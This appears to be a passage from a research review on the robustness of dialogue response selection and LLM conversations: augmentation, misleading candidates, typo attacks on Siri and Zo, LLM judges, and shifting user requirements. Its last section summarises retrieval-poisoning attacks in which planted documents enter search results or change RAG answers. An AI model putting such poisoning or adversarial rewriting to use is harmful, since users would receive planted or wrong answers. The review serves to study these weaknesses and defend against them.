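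DialAug's own way of altering the context, ConMix, replaces about 30% of the context's tokens with the tokens at the same positions in another conversation. Unlike Du and Black's method, DialAug uses the altered contexts only in training, so it does not slow the system down in use.

Poddar and colleagues found that training with ConMix made the model more robust to common kinds of damage than training with simpler alterations did. The five kinds they tested included typing errors and missing turns. Neither resembles the words that ConMix mixes in, so this is some evidence that robustness transfers to damage unlike that seen in training. The earlier gains from training on shortened contexts are weaker evidence, because the training and the test used the same kind of damage.

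The method assumes that the right reply stays the same when nearly a third of the context changes. Poddar and colleagues argue that long conversations contain enough redundant information for this to hold. But if a reply depends on three particular words, each with a 70% chance of staying unchanged, all three remain in only about a third of the altered contexts. In the rest, the model may learn to give the same reply even though at least one of the words it depends on is missing.

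*Small Changes Make Big Differences* (2021) applies a similar idea to the reply, for example by deleting random words and treating the result as another version of the same pair. Mask-and-fill also alters true replies, but labels the results as wrong. The two methods are compatible only if the first preserves the reply's meaning and the second destroys it. Random deletion can reverse the meaning by removing a single "not".

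ConMix might also help against misleading replies. It adds words from another conversation to a context, then uses that conversation's true reply as a wrong reply to the altered context. The altered context and the wrong reply share words, so the model is trained to reject replies despite some overlap. Poddar and colleagues' robustness tests changed only the contexts, so they do not show whether this training would help when a candidate reply copies an utterance from the conversation.

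## Do the findings hold for systems in use?

Misleading candidates probably matter more in a working chatbot than the standard Ubuntu test suggests, because the chatbot's search tends to return replies that resemble the conversation. In a test that imitated this search, BERT chose a suitable reply less often than a random pick would have. There is little evidence from finished products, though researchers have sent misspelled questions to a few commercial assistants. Most recent studies test large language models on related tasks rather than on response selection.

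### Candidates that come from a search

A working system either scores every stored utterance or first narrows the pool with a search. Han and colleagues argue that misleading candidates will almost always be present either way. To imitate a service, they took 549 conversations from their test corpus and an internal service's logs. A dual encoder found the ten stored utterances closest to each conversation, and three annotators judged whether each one made sense as a reply. An utterance counted as suitable only if all three accepted it.

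BERT scored 36.2% on the test with retrieved replies mentioned earlier, compared with 86.4% on the ordinary test. Debiasing and the extra training tasks together raised the score on retrieved replies to 40.4%.

The fall is worse than it looks, because far more of the retrieved candidates were suitable. If conversation i has kᵢ suitable replies among its ten, a random pick succeeds with probability kᵢ/10. Averaged over N conversations, this is

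(1/N) Σ kᵢ/10 = suitable replies / all replies ≈ 0.44,

however the suitable replies are spread across conversations. A random pick would therefore score about 44% here but only 10% on the ordinary test. BERT went from 8.6 times chance to about 0.8 times chance.

With 549 conversations, the sampling error is about two points, so BERT's shortfall of nearly eight points is unlikely to be due to chance. The best model's shortfall of 3.6 points is less certain. The models' scores may also be too high, because Han and colleagues used this same test to choose which saved version of each model to report.

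A model can do worse than chance if the cue it relies on is stronger in bad replies than in good ones. The search had already removed most off-topic replies, so similarity to the conversation no longer separated good candidates from bad ones. The most similar candidates may often have repeated or rephrased something already said, and BERT also tended to prefer such replies in the cases that annotators wrote. But Han and colleagues do not sort the errors on retrieved candidates by type, so this explanation is unconfirmed. They also do not report how often the search's first result was suitable, which would show whether reranking with BERT helped.

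SMN, by contrast, beat chance on Douban, where the candidates also came from a search. That search used keywords, whereas Han and colleagues used a neural model that may have scored replies somewhat as BERT does. If so, its top ten results would have included many of the wrong replies that BERT scores highest.

Han and colleagues take the improvement from their remedies as evidence that robustness to misleading replies matters in real use, but the evidence is mixed. Debiasing alone raised the score on the written cases by 4.1 points and the score on retrieved replies by only 0.3, which is less than the usual variation between training runs. The extra tasks alone raised them by 3.5 and 2.6 points, respectively.

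The test also leaves out some things a live service can do, such as declining to answer when no candidate scores highly enough or asking the user for more detail.

### Misspelled questions to commercial assistants

In *Robustness Analysis on Natural Language Processing Based AI Q&A Robots*, Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2019) tested Apple's Siri and Microsoft's chatbot Zo as black boxes. They asked factual questions from three public collections and kept those that each assistant answered correctly. They then replaced one or more letters in a word, or swapped a word for one with a similar spelling, and asked again.

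In the table, "correct" is the percentage of original questions that the assistant answered correctly. "Failed" is the percentage of those questions that it got wrong after the change.

| Questions | Siri, correct | Siri, failed | Zo, correct | Zo, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | 20.6 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| CuratedTREC | 22.7 | 57.4 | 35.2 | 31.1 |
| WikiMovies-10k | 10.6 | 64.7 | 13.7 | 30.8 |

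These failure rates probably overstate how often the systems fail. Some changes produced a different question, as when "What is the density of gold?" became "What is the destiny of gold?" At least one reported failure also looks correct. When asked who the basketball player Allen Iverson "prays" for, Siri listed the teams he had played for, including the expected answer, the Philadelphia 76ers.

The researchers do not report asking the unaltered questions a second time. The test kept only questions that an assistant had answered correctly the first time, so any variation in its answers between attempts could only lower its score. An assistant whose answers varied would have failed some of these questions even without typing errors.

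Even so, Siri's losses are much larger than those of the BERT ranker that Poddar and colleagues tested, whose recall on Ubuntu V2 fell by only 2.0 points with typing errors. Length may explain part of the difference, because a short factual question often has one word that identifies what the user wants, while a support conversation usually mentions the problem several times.

Systems in use also work differently from response-selection models. Yuan and colleagues describe a typical question-answering robot that extracts keywords from the user's question, compares them with stored questions, and returns the answers attached to the closest matches. If no match is good enough, the robot turns to a database of facts, a web search or a follow-up question. A response-selection model instead compares the reply with the whole conversation. The test on Siri and Zo shows that typing errors could make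 a product fail in 2019, but not that a ranking model was responsible, because outsiders cannot tell which part of the product failed.

The researchers suggest checking the spelling when the robot finds no answer and asking the user to confirm the correction. This would catch many ordinary errors, but it would miss "destiny" and "pray", which are spelled correctly. Detecting those requires a model that checks whether words fit the rest of the question.

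Xue and colleagues automated this kind of test in 2020. Their method finds a question's keywords from its grammatical structure and replaces them with typing errors or similarly spelled words. They report a "high success rate" against Google Assistant and DrQA, a research question-answering system, but give no figures in their abstract. DrQA's list of top answers also contained fewer correct ones, and these ranked lower, so the attack affected more than the first answer, as in visual dialogue. People of different ages and native languages understood most of the altered questions, so these failures are better evidence of over-sensitivity.

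Yuan and colleagues also held short conversations with several customer-service robots, which they do not name. In one, the user entered the train number G7097, and the robot found no information about it. When the user then asked when the train would run again, the robot asked for the train number. Although this is only one conversation, it illustrates how a product may never pass earlier turns to its model, a problem that benchmarks with ready-made contexts cannot reveal. Altering those turns would then have no effect, and the system would look robust.

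### Language models as judges of replies

Large language models can also score replies that people or other systems have written. In the DailyDialog++ test described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better at rejecting misleading replies than at accepting suitable ones. Most of the figures from that test first appeared in *SLIDE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), so they describe models that are now old.

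Both papers compare these models with a much smaller one, based on a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters. The smaller model accepted 91.8% of the suitable replies and rejected 90.3% of the misleading ones, compared with 80.4% and 97.4% for GPT-4. Its overall accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 88.9% for GPT-4. The smaller model had an advantage because it had trained on misleading replies from the same collection as the test.

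The better classifier would not necessarily be better at choosing a reply. Suppose a judge says only yes or no to each of six candidates, one suitable and five misleading. The system picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all six if the judge rejects everything. If the judge accepts a suitable reply with probability a and a misleading one with probability p, and its errors are independent, the system picks the suitable reply with probability

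a × [1 − (1 − p)⁶] / (6p) + (1 − a) × (1 − p)⁵ / 6.

This gives about 78% for GPT-4 and 73% for the small model. GPT-4 scores higher because there are five misleading candidates to reject and only one suitable one to accept. Its advantage would grow with more misleading candidates.

Graded scores could improve on both results, since a suitable reply with a low score can still be selected if the others score lower. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, someone asks about a weekend trip to Paris. A language model working alone gave 4.5 out of 5 to a reply about the Eiffel Tower and 4.3 to one praising the Great Wall and the Chinese food. The second score is clearly wrong as an absolute judgement, but a response selection system would still choose the Eiffel Tower reply. The margin is so small, however, that a slight change in wording might reverse the order.

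Zhao and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 600 replies from DailyDialog++. The correlation was 0.670 for Claude 3 alone. It rose to 0.753 when the small model's output was both added to the prompt and used to adjust the resulting score, but fell to 0.617 when the output was only added to the prompt. The raters also considered how natural and engaging each reply was, so a higher correlation does not necessarily mean better detection of replies that don't fit.

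These experiments test whether language models accept misleading replies, but not whether a harmless edit to a reply changes their judgement of it. The closest evidence comes from document search, where Tamber and Lin inserted the user's query into unrelated passages. This often misled a smaller model built for reranking, but not GPT-4o. A large model may therefore be less affected by words repeated from the query, but this is little evidence of how a synonym or typing error would affect its judgement of an otherwise good reply.

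### Long conversations with language models

Most experiments that insert irrelevant turns use language models that write their own answers. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks involving mathematics, code, database queries and calls to software tools, in which the user reveals the requirements over several messages. The researchers then added one or two turns by repeating an earlier turn or by inserting either filler such as "Hmm" or a remark on the same topic that had no bearing on the task.

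Average performance across six models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, fell by about 7.9% with the on-topic remarks and by 2.5% to 3% with repetition or filler. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative drops, but the difference is small. For Llama 3.3, which averaged 79% on the original tasks, a relative drop of 7.9% would be 6.2 points instead of 7.9. In a further test with one to five irrelevant remarks, performance fell as more were added.

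On-topic remarks did more damage than filler, much as on-topic wrong replies are harder for a response-selection model to reject than random ones. However, the context in response selection is fixed, while a language model replies throughout the conversation, so an irrelevant remark can lead it to write something misleading that it later relies on.

Singh and colleagues also tested a remedy that resembles the filter in MSN. A second language model periodically replaces the older turns with a condensed version that leaves out irrelevant material. This raised scores on the altered conversations by about 4 to 7 points. Unlike in the attack on MSN, they compared the same models with and without the remedy, so their experiment is better evidence that removing irrelevant turns helps. But condensing can lose information. On a task that required describing tables, the quality score fell from 0.18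 to 0.09 when they removed the safeguard that leaves some conversations uncondensed.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studies what happens when a user suggests a change and then accepts or rejects it. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. Partway through, the user proposes two bags instead. The answer stays $300 if the user drops the idea and becomes $150 if they go ahead with it.

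The researchers built 414 tasks of this kind, again covering mathematics, code, databases and tool calls. They tested eight models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| What the user adds to the task | Should the answer change? | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Two clarifying questions | No | not tested | 51.0 |
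| A change, then rejects it | No | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| A change, then accepts it | Yes | 85.1 | 49.9 |

The clarifying questions control for the extra length. They lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, while a rejected change lowered it by 8.1. So roughly half of the loss after a rejection may come from having two more user messages, and the rest from the suggestion itself. The models scored 90.9% when a single message stated the new version directly, so the difficulty of the new tasks does not explain why accepted changes were harder.

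Comparing rejected and accepted changes is close to the paired test described earlier, because the two conversations are identical until the user's decision. Models made errors after both kinds of decision. GPT-5.6 Luna used a pay rate that the user had rejected, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept a car payment at 20% of a paycheck after the user had agreed to 21%.

Chen and colleagues then examined tasks that a model had solved without a proposed change but failed with one. When the change was rejected, 59.6% of these wrong answers contained the rejected detail. When it was accepted, 31.0% contained the detail it had replaced. The automatic check also searched explanations and code comments, so it could count a detail that had not caused the error.

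In four of the models, accuracy fell by 20.8 points after the user proposed and rejected four changes, compared with 8.1 points after four clarifying exchanges.

Newer models were not always more robust. In the pooled published results for the four kinds of task, a rejected change lowered accuracy by about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 9 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 10 for Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may already be out of date.

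The drop from 91.7% to 55.4% when the task was spread over several turns deserves some caution. On the database tasks, five models that scored between 92% and 99% in one message all scored 42% or 43% over several turns. Such similar scores from different models may mean that something in the test format makes many of these tasks fail. In a manual check, the simulated user passed on the required information in 98.6% of the relevant messages, so missing information alone is unlikely to explain the failures. A problem with the format would affect the comparison between single messages and multi-turn conversations more than the comparison among multi-turn conversations.

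None of these tasks involves choosing from a list, so the losses cannot be converted into recall, but they suggest a useful test for response selection. A user could consider reinstalling Ubuntu and then decide against it, and one of the candidate replies could give reinstallation instructions. That reply would match something the user said but no longer fit. It would resemble the coupon reply that SMN and DAM preferred in the conversation about nuts, which also suited an earlier part of the exchange.

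### Text planted in the pool

An attacker who can add text to a system's collection must still get the search to return it. Many modern systems search with a dual encoder, a method called dense retrieval. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether altered documents could enter the top ten results for a chosen query. The attacker could add documents to the collection but saw only the top ten results for each query.

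The researchers used 300 queries from MS MARCO, a collection based on real web searches. They also passed the search results to a second model, which reads the query and each document together and reranks the documents, as a response-selection model does with retrieved replies. The last column covers altered documents among the 100 that the second model reranked.

| Document's original rank | In the top ten after the search | In the top ten after reranking |
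|---|---|---|
| 101 to 200 | 55.4% | 13.5% |
| 201 to 1,000 | 51.9% | 8.6% |
| Below 1,000 | 34.9% | 4.9% |

The table only weakly supports Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the altered documents remain effective against the reranker. If the reranker had sorted the 100 documents at random, 10% of the altered ones would have reached the top ten, and only the first group exceeded that. On average, the altered documents finished in the lower half of the list.

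A second model can therefore remove much of the attacker's gain, but the protection may depend on how that model was trained. This reranker was trained on documents that the search returned, which included plausible but wrong results. A response-selection model trained on random negatives gets few such examples, and BERT usually ranked a copied utterance above the true reply. Such a model might reject fewer planted replies than the reranker, although nobody has tested this with the same attack.

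Each altered document also targeted a single known query. An attacker cannot predict the exact wording of a future conversation, but customers often contact support about the same problems, so a planted reply might match many of their messages reasonably well.

Many current assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer based on retrieved documents rather than showing the user a retrieved text. In *The Silent Saboteur*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) added one slightly altered document to a collection of more than 8.8 million. They counted an attack as successful if the system gave a wrong answer to a factual question or changed its position on a controversial one.

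Song and colleagues attacked systems they had built themselves, not commercial products. The attack succeeded in 40% to 47% of cases, depending on the kind of question and on whether Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o generated the answer. The altered document was among the three given to the language model in 64% to 79% of cases, and it changed the answer in 55% to 69% of those. Each test had only 100 questions, so the differences between the models mean little.

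Planting text may be easier in a system where a language model writes the reply from retrieved documents than in one that selects a reply, because the text only has to be among the documents retrieved, not ranked first. The model can still ignore the planted text or weigh it against the other documents, which is probably why 31% to 45% of the planted documents that were retrieved did not change the answer. A response-selection system has no such step, so the user receives a planted reply word for word if it gets the highest score.
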